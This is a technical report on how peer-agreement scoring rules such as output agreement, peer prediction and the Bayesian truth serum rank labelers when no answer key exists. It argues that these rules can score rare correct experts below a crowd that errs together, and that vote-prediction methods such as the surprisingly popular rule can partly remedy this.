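# Why scoring labelers by agreement can penalize rare experts, and which remedies help

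## Scoring labelers when no one can check the answers

Many organisations collect answers they cannot check. Online courses have students grade one another's essays, journal editors rely on referees, and technology companies hire people to label pictures and texts. In this report, a labeler is any person or AI model that answers questions or judges items for someone else. The overseer collects the answers and must decide which to use and whom to trust. Because the overseer has no answer key, they usually score a labeler by comparing the labeler's answers with those other labelers gave to the same questions.

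*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) lists some reasons the truth can be unavailable: only the patient knows which side effects she felt, a long-term forecast may come true after everyone involved has died, and nobody observes the results of a policy that a government did not choose. When the truth is available, Lehmann advises against scoring people by comparing their answers with each other's, because scoring them against the truth gives better incentives. That leaves comparison for the many cases where the truth is unavailable.

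The simplest way to score labelers when no one can check their answers is to reward them for matching each other. In the ESP Game, an online game from 2004, two players see the same image and type words for it, and they score points when they type the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, report that the game has produced labels for over a hundred million images. They also note that employers on crowdsourcing sites may pay a worker more when her answer matches the majority's. Agreement scoring is any rule that pays or ranks a labeler by how well her answers match those of her peers.

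Developers train and test models on labels, so a mistake that most labelers share can end up in the model or the test. People also increasingly take advice from models on questions they cannot check themselves. Someone who asks several models the same question and accepts the most common answer is in the same position as the overseer.

### Three jobs for one score

An overseer usually wants a scoring rule to do three things: get labelers to report what they really think, produce reports that combine into the right answer, and show who is skilled, so that the overseer knows whom to rehire and whom to trust when labelers disagree. A rule that does one of these can fail at another, as the following example from peer grading shows.

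*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) simulated classes of 500 students in which each student graded four classmates' work on a scale from 0 to 10. One very crude rule it tested averages the four grades for a piece of work and scores each grader by the squared distance between her grade and that average, with smaller distances earning better scores. As long as the simulated students graded honestly, their scores over a semester with many assignments tracked their real accuracy almost perfectly, even though the rule did not use the true grades.

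But under this rule, graders score better if they shade their honest grades toward the course average. Suppose the course average is 7 and an essay looks to one grader like a 3. Some of that low impression is probably due to chance or her own harshness, so the other graders will most likely give it more than a 3, and she does better to report a 5, halfway to the average. In the simulations, hedging this way raised a student's ranking whether few or many others were also hedging.

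A 5 may well be a sensible estimate from a single grader, but hedging causes a problem when the overseer pools the reports. If all four graders see a 3 and hedge by reporting a 5, the average is 5, even though four separate impressions of 3 are good evidence that the essay deserves much less. So a rule that measured skill well among honest graders gives them a reason to stop being honest, which makes the final grade less accurate.

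The peer truth serum rewards a grader for matching a randomly chosen peer, and gives a larger reward when the grade they agree on is rare. Burrell and Schoenebeck tested it on real grades from a university course and found that most of the manipulations they tried would have gained students little, but the rewards were a poor guide to who graded accurately. Most of the other rules designed to encourage honesty also ranked honest graders less accurately than the crude rule did. Two rules that added a statistical model of how students grade came closest to both resisting manipulation and identifying accurate graders.

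Both settings favoured the crude rule, though. The simulated graders were harsh or lenient at random, with errors centred on zero, so their mistakes largely cancelled and the average of four grades was a decent estimate of the true grade. In the real course, the "true" grades came partly from an algorithm that used the peer grades, which makes closeness to one's peers look somewhat more like accuracy than it is. Neither setting included a question on which most graders err in the same direction, which is where a labeler who knows better than her peers is most useful.

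### Signals, priors and equilibria

Arguments about honest reporting use a few terms from game theory. A labeler's signal is the private information she gets about the question, such as what she sees in a picture, what she remembers from school, or her impression of an essay. Her prior is the set of probabilities she would assign before getting any signal. Most of the theory assumes a shared prior, meaning that all labelers start from the same probabilities and differ only in their signals.

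An example from Lehmann, with some invented numbers, shows how a labeler's signal combines with the shared prior. A picture may show an Iberian lynx, another kind of lynx, or no lynx at all, and the prior gives these probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The picture in fact shows an Iberian lynx. An ordinary labeler can tell a lynx from other animals but cannot tell lynxes apart, so her signal rules out only "no lynx", and her probability for "Iberian" rises from 10% to 25% (10 out of the remaining 40). A zoologist gets a finer signal, and her probability rises to 100%. Waggoner and Chen define a signal this way, as the set of possibilities that a person cannot tell apart from the true one. On this definition a signal can be vague but never false, because the set always includes the truth. A labeler answers wrongly when her vague signal, combined with the prior, makes a false answer look most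 likely.

A set of strategies, one for each labeler, is an equilibrium if no labeler can expect to gain by changing hers while the others keep theirs. Suppose labelers earn a point for each match and everyone else types "lynx". The zoologist then gains nothing by typing "Iberian lynx" and probably loses a point. Everyone typing "lynx" is therefore an equilibrium, as is everyone typing "cat", or everyone typing "picture" without looking. Waggoner and Chen show that the matching rule can at best draw out the correct answer according to the labelers' common knowledge. Common knowledge is what all of them know, and know that the others know, and so on, so it excludes the zoologist's extra knowledge.

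Theorists developed a family of rules called peer prediction to improve on scoring by agreement. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the method under that name. Each rater reports only her signal. Assuming that report is true, the system uses the prior to calculate the probability of each possible report from another rater, then pays the first rater according to how well this forecast fits the other rater's actual report. The payment formula is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster earns the most on average by stating her real probabilities. A false signal produces a worse forecast, so each rater does best by reporting honestly if the others do, which makes honest reporting an equilibrium.

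That guarantee applies only if a labeler expects the others to be honest. Other equilibria exist, and Waggoner and Chen prove that almost every rule of this kind has one from which the overseer learns nothing. They also prove that no rule can make honesty strictly the best choice for every possible group of labelers, so a designer has to know or assume something about how the labelers' information is related. In practice, a labeler who cannot follow how her report affects her pay also has no particular reason to respond to the incentive. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 rules, found that the evidence that they make people more truthful is sparse and weak, largely because most of the rules are so hard to explain.

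Even a perfect guarantee of honesty would cover only one of the three jobs, because an honest labeler can still be wrong. Whether honest reports produce the right answer depends on how good the labelers' information is and how the overseer combines their reports.

### Why majorities are reliable, and when they are reliably wrong

The obvious way to combine answers is majority voting, which has a good mathematical argument behind it. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group voting between two options, one of them correct. Suppose that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's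 *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where a few tosses may mislead but many tosses reveal the bias.

When each voter is right more than half the time, adding two voters to a group makes its majority more likely to be right. The new voters change the result only if the existing vote was decided by a margin of one and both of them vote for the losing side. They are more likely to correct a wrong result than to overturn a right one, by a ratio of *p* to 1 − *p*, where *p* is each voter's chance of being right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the ratio is three to two, and each further pair of voters makes the group slightly more accurate.

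This calculation also applies when *p* is one half or less. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the ratio is two to three, and each additional pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
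| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

People probably do no worse than a coin flip over all the questions they face, but the overseer has to answer particular questions, and some of these are misleading, meaning that most labelers choose the same wrong answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. As Scientific American's *Hive Mind* recounts, most said yes because they know Philadelphia as a large and historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Asking people how sure they are doesn't fix the problem, because they are often as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one.

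Misleading questions also explain why it is not enough to keep labelers from copying each other. Secret voting stops one vote from influencing another, but votes can still go wrong together when they have a common cause, such as the same misleading evidence or the same schoolbook. Condorcet's argument requires both that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely right than wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why it is hard to justify both assumptions at once. Across all questions, people are plausibly right more often than not, but their errors are not independent, because a question that misleads one of them tends to mislead the rest. On a single question, with all its common causes held fixed, the votes may well be independent, but it is no longer safe to assume that each voter is more likely right than wrong.

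A made-up example shows how much of the theorem still holds when some questions mislead most labelers. Each labeler answers a hundred yes-or-no questions, with a 90% chance of being right on eighty of them and a 10% chance on the other twenty, which are misleading. A single labeler will get about 74 questions right, and the majority of a large group will get about 80, a worthwhile improvement. Adding more labelers won't raise the score further, because the majority will still get the twenty misleading questions wrong. Without the answer key, the overseer can't identify those questions from the size of the majority, because about nine in ten labelers agree on each question whether they are right or wrong.

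### Maine and Florida

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) uses the example of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, presumably because it lies furthest south on the Atlantic coast and they picture Africa as lying to the south. The right answer is Maine, because the coast slants north-east, towards Africa. According to Business Insider's *Which US state is closest to Africa?*, Quoddy Head, a peninsula in Maine, is about 3,154 miles from the coast of Morocco, while the easternmost point of Florida is about 4,085 miles from the nearest African village.

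Suppose that an overseer who does not know this asks 100 labelers the question. Ten of them know that the answer is Maine, and the other ninety guess Florida. The ten are the rare experts, labelers who are right where most of their peers are wrong, and the ninety are the crowd. The experts also know that most people say Florida, while the crowd does not realize that Maine is a possible answer.

If everyone answers honestly, the overseer sees ninety votes for Florida and ten for Maine. To do all three jobs, a scoring rule would have to leave the ten willing to write "Maine", lead the overseer to that answer, and score the ten above the ninety. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that an expert who expects to be compared with the crowd may know the answer is Maine and still report Florida. Rules differ in how they score the ten who do write "Maine", but every rule that uses only the answers starts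 from the same tally. The overseer would see that tally too if the question were which state Miami is in and ten labelers were careless.

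## How agreement scoring ranks an expert below the crowd

The overseer in the Africa example has ninety votes for Florida and ten for Maine. Suppose they score the labelers by output agreement, which pairs each labeler with a random peer and gives her one point if their answers match. Nine of an expert's 99 peers also wrote "Maine", so her expected score is 9/99, or about 0.09. A member of the crowd has 89 peers who also wrote "Florida", so her expected score is about 0.90. If the overseer reads these scores as a measure of skill, they will rank the ten people who know the answer below everyone else.

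An expert who predicts how her peers will answer can raise her expected score from 0.09 to 0.91 by writing "Florida", which matches 90 of the other 99 answers. For this reason, Lehmann calls output agreement a disguised guessing game.

An expert may assume that others believe what she believes (the false-consensus effect) and so see no reason to lie. She writes "Maine", expects to do well and gets 0.09. The overseer misjudges her, but her correct answer is still in the data. If all ten experts foresee the tally and write "Florida", everyone gets a perfect score and the right answer is lost.

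Output agreement rewards honesty if each labeler thinks her own answer is also the one a peer is most likely to give. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls this the self-dominating assumption. It fails for an expert who has a different answer but knows that most people say Florida.

An expert's agreement score depends on which peers she is compared with. She would score a full point if the overseer compared her only with the other nine experts. Lehmann describes a trial with 1,284 participants, some of whom heard that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", a separate group of proficient forecasters. These participants made more accurate forecasts than people with no reward for accuracy. But an overseer must know who is proficient to set up such a reference group, and in the Africa example they don't.

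### Paying more for a rare match

The peer truth serum gives a reward of 1/*R* for a match, where *R* is an estimate of how common the answer is, so matching on a rare answer earns more. Whether this helps the experts depends on where *R* comes from.

Suppose first that *R* is the observed frequency of the answer among the labeler's own peers. An expert matches with probability 9/99 and scores 99/9 when she does, so her expected score is 1. A member of the crowd matches with probability 89/99 and scores 99/89, so his expected score is also 1. The rule no longer ranks the expert last, but only because it gives everyone the same expected score, including a labeler who tosses a coin between the two states.

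Now suppose *R* is what the overseer expected before seeing the votes, say 3% for Maine and 97% for Florida. An expert's expected score is 0.09/0.03, or about 3, and a crowd member's is about 0.93. The expert now ranks above the crowd, and she has no reason to switch to "Florida", which would give her an expected score of only 0.94. But her actual score varies widely, because she gets 33 points about one time in eleven and nothing otherwise.

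The experts score higher here because Maine got more votes than the overseer expected. If the overseer had expected 15% for Maine, an expert would earn about 0.61 and a member of the crowd about 1.06. And if the question were which state Miami is in, ten careless labelers who all wrote "Maine" would earn the same 3 points as the experts, given the same 3% expectation. So the scores depend mostly on the choice of *R*. The Bayesian truth serum, covered later, gets its expectation from the labelers themselves.

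A badly chosen *R* can also give labelers a reason to lie. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2018) gives the condition *R* must meet. A labeler who knows only her own signal judges how likely a peer is to have each answer in mind. That probability, divided by *R* for the same answer, must be highest for her own answer. If *R* is far too low for one answer, everyone has a reason to give it. Suppose the overseer sets *R* at 0.5% for Maine, and a member of the crowd thinks one peer in a hundred will write "Maine". She expects 2 points from "Maine" and about 1 from "Florida", so she writes "Maine" even though she believes the answer is Florida.

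Radanovic and Faltings propose testing different values of *R* on successive groups of labelers and favouring the values that produce the most disagreement, because in their model honest reports disagree more than strategic ones. The number of dishonest reports then grows only with the logarithm of the number of labelers. This method finds an *R* that gets labelers to report what they think, but the crowd still thinks the answer is Florida.

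If an expert is the only one of the hundred labelers to write "Maine", she has nobody to match, so a rule that pays only for matches gives her zero, however large *R* is.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Scoring many questions together lets the designer estimate how often labelers would agree by chance. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses this mainly to deal with laziness. Labelers who screen pictures for adult content can agree perfectly by marking every picture "clean" without looking. The paper's rule gives a labeler one point if she agrees with a peer on a shared question, then subtracts the pair's expected chance agreement, estimated from their answers to other questions. Two labelers who always say "clean" each get one point for the shared question and lose one for chance agreement, so they score zero. Labelers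 who answer by tossing coins also average zero.

An example shows what this correction does to an expert. A pool of labelers answers many yes-or-no questions, and the truth is "yes" for half of them. Experts make up 10% of the pool and are always right. A fraction *q* of the questions are misleading, and everyone in the crowd gets these wrong. The truth is also "yes" for half of the misleading questions. Everyone therefore says "yes" half the time, so two labelers would agree by chance half the time, and the rule subtracts 0.5.

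If *q* is 0.3, 70% of questions mislead no one. All labelers agree on these, and each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the other 30%, an expert agrees only with the other experts and scores 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, while a member of the crowd scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Averaged over all questions, the expected score is 0.23 for an expert and 0.47 for a crowd member, and the whole gap comes from the questions that the expert gets right and the crowd gets wrong.

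The expert's expected score is 0.5 − 0.9*q* and the crowd member's is 0.5 − 0.1*q*, so the expert is behind whenever any questions are misleading. Once *q* passes five ninths, her expected score is negative, and an overseer would rank her below someone who answers by tossing a coin.

The expert ranks below the crowd mainly because its members make the same mistakes. Suppose instead that each member of the crowd is wrong on a fraction *q* of the questions, but on different questions from everyone else. The expert's score stays the same, because she still disagrees with each of them as often as before, but their scores fall sharply because they now disagree with one another too.

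| Fraction of questions a crowd member gets wrong | Expert | Crowd member, if the crowd errs together | Crowd member, if each errs independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.13 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If mistakes are independent, the expert outscores the crowd until *q* reaches five ninths, the point at which a random peer becomes wrong more often than right. This agrees with a lemma Dasgupta and Ghosh prove, that a labeler's expected reward rises with her accuracy if her peer is right more than half the time and falls with it if the peer is right less often than that. They assume that every labeler can reach at least 50% accuracy, and suggest that the overseer screen labelers on questions with known answers.

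If the crowd errs together on 30% of questions, each member is 70% accurate and would easily pass that screening. The lemma still doesn't protect the expert, because it multiplies the two labelers' chances of being right, which assumes their mistakes are unrelated.

### More than two possible answers

When there are more than two possible answers, rewarding labelers only for matching each other gives them a new reason to misreport. Suppose two students grade essays from one to five. If one thinks an essay deserves a one, the other is more likely to think it deserves a one or a two. Both can then gain by agreeing to report "one" whenever they think an essay deserves either grade.

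Matching is safe from such merging if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely for a peer. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) checked how often this condition holds, using 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the grading questions with three options and for none of those with four or five.

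Their own rule, correlated agreement, removes the temptation by changing what counts as a match. For each pair of answers *i* and *j*, let Δ be the probability that two labelers give *i* and *j* on the same question, minus the probability that they would do so on two unrelated questions:

Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*)

The rule treats a pair as a match whenever Δ is positive. A "one" and a "two" on the same essay count as agreement, so the students gain nothing by merging them. As in the earlier rule, labelers lose a point if their labels match across unrelated questions. The expected payment is the sum of Δ over the pairs that count as matches. Honest labelers collect every positive Δ and no negative one, so no other way of reporting can earn more. A labeler who ignores the question gets zero on average, because each row of Δ sums to zero.

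Correlated agreement could help some experts, such as a zoologist who writes "Iberian lynx" where other labelers write "lynx". If the overseer knows that the two labels tend to occur on the same pictures, the rule would count them as a match. But it may then fail to distinguish similar answers. In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, if "ape" and "monkey" go together with the same set of peer answers, a labeler who writes "ape" for every monkey scores no worse. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states that honesty is strictly best when no two rows and no two columns of the table of signs are identical.

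None of this helps the Maine expert, because her answer contradicts the crowd's instead of refining it. With only two possible answers, correlated agreement reduces to Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, so the scores in the table above still apply as long as the overseer counts identical answers as matches.

### Paying for shared information

In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) propose a more general method, which pays each labeler the mutual information between her answers and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much one set of answers reduces uncertainty about the other. Two labelers who always give the same answer to balanced yes-or-no questions share one bit per question, and two whose answers are unrelated share none. Two who always give opposite answers also share one bit, since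 a "yes" from one reveals a "no" from the other.

In the example where the crowd errs together, an expert and a member of the crowd share 1 − H(*q*) bits, where

H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.3 this is about 0.12 bits. Two experts share a full bit, and so do two members of the crowd. Averaged over the pool, an expert's expected score is about 0.21 bits and a crowd member's is about 0.91. The expert's score is less than a quarter of the crowd member's, compared with about half under the chance correction.

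At *q* = 0.5 the expert's answers share no information with the crowd's, so she gets credit only when the overseer happens to pair her with another expert. As *q* rises further, the crowd becomes wrong so reliably that her answers predict theirs again, and her score recovers. At *q* = 1 her answers share one bit with everyone's and she looks perfectly informative, although her chance-corrected score was −0.40.

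However, a labeler who is always wrong beside a crowd that is always right also shares one bit of mutual information with everyone. Mutual information measures how well answers predict each other, so it stays the same if someone swaps all her yeses and noes. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that a very broad class of rules has this limit. If labelers agree to relabel their signals, for instance by reporting "good" for bad and "bad" for good, a designer who doesn't know the prior cannot guarantee that honesty always pays strictly more.

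They regard relabeling as an unnatural strategy because it takes extreme coordination. That seems right when people are trying to cheat, but honest labelers who share a misconception produce the same pattern of answers without coordinating.

### What the truthfulness theorems guarantee

Theorists use several versions of the claim that a rule rewards honesty. They differ in strength:

| Guarantee | Meaning | Example of a rule that has it |
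|---|---|---|
| Proper | If everyone else is honest, no labeler can expect to earn more by being dishonest | Correlated agreement |
| Informed truthful | No set of strategies earns more than honesty by all, and any set in which someone ignores her signal earns strictly less | Correlated agreement |
| Strongly truthful | Honesty by all earns strictly more than anything else, except when everyone relabels in the same way | The chance correction, for yes-or-no questions with positively correlated signals |
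| Dominantly truthful | A labeler earns most by honesty whatever the others do | Mutual information, with a very large number of questions |

All four guarantees in the table compare what a labeler earns by being honest with what she would earn by using another strategy, not with what better or worse labelers earn. The guarantees would still hold if an overseer paid everyone born in May twice as much as everyone else. An expert can therefore rank last even when honesty is her best strategy.

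Shnayder and colleagues also rely on three assumptions: that the questions are alike in advance, that swapping two labelers would not change the distribution of signals, and that the labelers know this distribution. They can relax the second a little by letting labelers differ, as long as the same pairs of answers are positively correlated for every pair of labelers. In the yes-or-no example, this condition holds when *q* is below one half. An expert who knows only the true answers then does best by reporting them. At *q* = 0.3, she earns 0.23 by answering honestly, zero by always saying "yes", and −0.23 by reversing her answers.

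But a rare expert often also knows what the crowd will say. At *q* = 0.3, an expert who can predict the crowd's answer to each question can earn 0.47 by giving that answer instead of her own, about double what she would earn by answering honestly. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they assume that a labeler's report depends only on her signal, and that her signal is one of the answers she could report. An expert who believes that the answer is Maine and that the others will say Florida has two pieces of information but can report only one.

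The mutual-information rule has the same gap. Its guarantee relies on the fact that processing a signal, by garbling it or merging its values, can never increase the information it shares with a peer's answer. The guarantee doesn't cover an expert who copies the crowd's answer, because the expert then uses a second signal, knowledge of what the crowd will say, which predicts most peers' answers better than the expert's knowledge of the truth does.

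*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for labelers who differ more widely. It cites an earlier proof that a rule that collects only answers cannot strictly reward honesty among labelers of different types unless the designer knows how their signals are distributed. The method estimates those distributions from reports on many questions. Doing this for every pair of labelers would take far too many reports, so the method sorts labelers into a few clusters with similar habits and learns how the clusters' answers relate to one another. On eight real crowdsourcing datasets, a small number of clusters was enough to keep the resulting error small.

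In one illustration of the method, students who grade essays fall into three clusters. The first grades accurately, the second uses only the grades A and E, and the third consists of contrarians who give good grades to bad essays and bad grades to good ones. The system might learn to reward a student in the second cluster for giving an A to an essay that a contrarian gives an E.

In the yes-or-no example with *q* = 0.7, a system like this would learn that an expert's "yes" goes with the crowd's "no", and would reward her when her answer differs from the crowd's. Her expected score would rise from −0.13 to 0.23. A crowd member's expected score would still be 0.47, and the system could not identify which of the two clusters is the contrarian one. (Agarwal and colleagues could name the clusters in their illustration because they had made up the graders.) The method also assumes that labelers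 use no information beyond their signals, so it does not cover an expert who can predict the crowd.

### Whether the payments track quality

A rule might still rank labelers well in practice, even if no theorem guarantees it. Burrell and Schoenebeck introduced the term measurement integrity for the extent to which a rule's payments measure the quality of each labeler's reports. A weak form requires only that payments separate the better half of labelers from the worse half. A stronger form requires the right ranking, and an even stronger form requires that the size of a payment reflect the size of the labeler's errors.

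They care about the payments labelers actually receive, not the average over many imaginary repetitions. In a course, as they put it, an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. The peer truth serum has the same problem because it awards 33 points for "Maine" only occasionally.

In Burrell and Schoenebeck's simulations and in the real course, plain output agreement was among the five rules that ranked honest graders best, ahead of the peer truth serum and their version of correlated agreement. One of the more sophisticated rules in the top five sometimes gave hugely negative payments, so an overseer could use its ranking but not its payment amounts. They also found that a rule's theoretical guarantee was a rather noisy guide to how well it resisted manipulation in their tests.

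A family of scoring rules can encourage accurate work and still measure accuracy poorly. In an experiment that Burrell and Schoenebeck describe, students on an artificial intelligence course earned extra credit for grading quizzes. Those whose credit came from an early version of the peer truth serum graded more accurately than those under simpler schemes. But in Burrell and Schoenebeck's own tests, the later version's rewards were a poor guide to accuracy. An overseer who reasonably uses such a rule to improve grading could still be wrong to hire people based on its scores.

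Evidence from forecasting is more favourable. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used five peer prediction rules to score the forecasters in 14 datasets without using the events' outcomes. For each event, they averaged the forecasts of the top-scoring tenth of forecasters, or of the top ten if that was more. These averages were significantly and consistently more accurate than the forecasts from four existing methods that also don't use outcomes. The choice among the five rules made no significant difference. So the peer scores did contain information about skill, and many different rules can apparently extract it.

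Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, show where that information comes from. They skip payments entirely and measure decision similarity, which is how often a person makes the same yes-or-no decision as others. Suppose that one doctor is right with probability *a*, another with probability *b*, and the peer they are compared with is right with probability *p*. If their mistakes are independent, the difference between the two doctors' expected agreement with that peer is

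(*a* − *b*)(2*p* − 1)

If two doctors are 90% and 70% accurate and a peer is 80% accurate, the better doctor agrees with the peer 74% of the time and the worse one 62%. If the peer is only 40% accurate, the better doctor agrees 42% of the time and the worse one 46%. Higher agreement therefore indicates more skill in the first case but less in the second.

Kurvers and colleagues then compared similarity with true accuracy in four datasets. In each one, people were right well over half the time on average.

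| Task | People | Cases | Rank correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing breast cancer | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Diagnosing skin cancer | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These correlations are strong, and they were useful for selection. People whom Kurvers and colleagues chose for their similarity on one set of cases were more accurate than average on other cases, even when the first set was small. This is good news for an overseer who has to hire radiologists without a record of their past accuracy.

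It works because the good performers resembled one another while the poor performers made different mistakes. The misleading-question example has the opposite pattern. At *q* = 0.3, the average labeler is right 73% of the time, well above one half, yet an expert agrees with only 73% of her peers' answers while a member of the crowd agrees with 97%. For agreement to identify experts, the group must be mostly right and its mistakes must be scattered. Kurvers and colleagues simulated correlated decisions and found that similarity nearly always remained a sign of accuracy, though a weaker one. But their simulations spread the correlation evenly over people and cases, and they acknowledge that the relationship can fail when the correlation differs systematically between subgroups.

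It also failed on part of their real data. High similarity went with high accuracy only in the cases where most people were right, not in those where most were wrong. So an overseer may have good reason to hire radiologists who usually agree with their colleagues, but still have little basis for deciding whom to believe when one radiologist dissents on a particular scan.

A dissenter's confidence may not show whether they are right, either. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had never spoken to each other and, on each question, took the answer of the more confident one. This beat the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but did worse than that member on questions that most people got wrong, because people were more confident in answers that others widely shared, whether or not those answers were true.

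## Rewarding answers that are more common than people predict

If ten labelers vote for Maine and ninety vote for Florida, the ten could be experts or they could be careless. The overseer can begin to tell these cases apart by asking every labeler for a vote prediction, an estimate of how the other labelers will answer.

Suppose labelers are asked which state Miami is in, and they know from experience that about one in ten of them clicks on the wrong answer. They predict that 10% will choose Maine, and 10% do. On the Africa question, most labelers can't see why anyone would choose Maine, so they predict 3% to allow for slips. Maine again gets 10%, which is over three times what they predicted.

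Rules that use vote predictions reward an answer for getting more votes than labelers predicted. They also let an expert report both her own answer and how she expects others to vote. For example, she can answer "Maine" and predict that 90% of labelers will choose Florida.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the best-known rule of this kind, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each labeler picks one answer and predicts the share of votes that every answer will get. Her score is the sum of two parts, which Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, define in essentially this way:

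Answer score = ln(*x*ₐ / *g*ₐ)

Prediction score = Σₖ *x*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *x*ₖ)

In the answer score, *a* is the labeler's answer, *x*ₐ is the share of labelers who gave it, and *g*ₐ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, found by averaging the logarithms of the predictions and taking the exponential of the result. The score is positive if the answer was more common than this mean prediction and negative if it was less common. In the prediction score, *p*ₖ is the labeler's prediction of answer *k*'s share, and the sum runs over all the answers. This score is zero if her predictions are exactly right and becomes more negative the further off they are.

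In the Africa example, the ninety members of the crowd predict 3% for Maine and 97% for Florida. The ten experts know how most people answer and correctly predict 10% and 90%.

| | Actual share | Geometric mean prediction | Answer score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, who answers "Maine" | 10% | 3.4% | +1.08 | 0 | +1.08 |
| Crowd member, who answers "Florida" | 90% | 96.3% | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.12 |

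The experts now rank first, and none of them has a reason to hide what she knows. If one switched to "Florida", her answer score would fall from +1.08 to about −0.06.

The hundred totals add up to zero. Mytsyk and colleagues note that this happens for any set of reports, honest or not, when the two parts have equal weight. A score therefore only measures how a labeler did relative to the others. A hundred people who knew nothing about geography would also average zero, and some of them would still rank highest.

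A single prediction of 0% for "Maine" makes the geometric mean zero and the answer's score infinite, and someone who has never thought of Maine might well predict 0%. The overseer therefore has to set a minimum prediction, and the experts' pay depends on that choice. If the whole crowd predicted the minimum, an expert would earn 2.07 with a minimum of 1% and 4.14 with a minimum of 0.1%.

### How many experts it takes

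Now suppose only one of the hundred labelers knows the answer is Maine. She correctly predicts 1% for it, while the other 99 predict 3% as before. Her answer score is about −1.09, and everyone else's total is about +0.01. She ranks last, as she would under output agreement.

If the experts predict the split correctly, their answer score has a simple form. Let *s* be the share of labelers who are experts and *c* the crowd's prediction for the experts' answer. Then each expert's answer score is

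(1 − *s*) ln(*s* / *c*)

This is zero when *s* equals *c*, meaning the experts' share is exactly what the crowd predicted. With a prediction of 3%, two experts in a hundred would each score −0.40, three would score zero, and five would each score +0.49. If the crowd had predicted 15% for Maine, ten experts would each score −0.36.

So the truth serum rewards a labeler for belonging to a group that is larger than the others expected, whether or not she is right. An overseer who wants to find experts therefore needs some reason to think that members of such groups are more likely to be right. The next example gives one, but it applies to large crowds. Suppose that 4% of all potential labelers know about Maine and the crowd predicts 3%. The experts should then come out ahead, but a random sample of a hundred labelers will contain fewer than three experts about 23% of the time, and any experts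 in such a sample will get negative answer scores.

### Two possible worlds

*Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) gives the example of doctors who tend to call tumours malignant, perhaps for good reasons. If a tumour is malignant, 90% of them say so, and if it is benign, 65% still say it is malignant. An overseer who sees 65% of the votes go to "malignant" should conclude that the tumour is benign, because a malignant one would have received about 90%.

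The overseer usually doesn't know these percentages, but the labelers may have a sense of them. A doctor who is unsure about the tumour will predict something between 65% and 90%, depending on how likely she thinks it is to be malignant. The average prediction therefore falls between the two figures, so "malignant" gets more votes than predicted if the tumour is malignant and fewer if it is benign.

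This argument supports the surprisingly popular rule, which Prelec and colleagues introduced in their work on the Philadelphia question. The overseer takes the ordinary average of the predictions for each answer's vote share, then chooses the answer whose actual share exceeds its average prediction. In the Africa example, the average prediction for Maine is 3.7% and its actual share is 10%, so the rule chooses Maine. With only one expert, the average prediction for Maine is about 3% and its actual share is 1%, so the rule chooses Florida.

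Prelec and colleagues made the argument exact with a model of the Philadelphia question. People start with odds of 7 to 5 that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Each person then gets a signal that leads her to vote yes or no. If Philadelphia is the capital, 20 people in 21 get a "yes" signal, and if it isn't, 2 in 3 still do. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows which of the two worlds she lives in. For any one person, the possibilities divide up like this, in chances out of 36:

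| | She votes yes | She votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is the capital | 20 | 1 |
| Philadelphia is not the capital | 10 | 5 |

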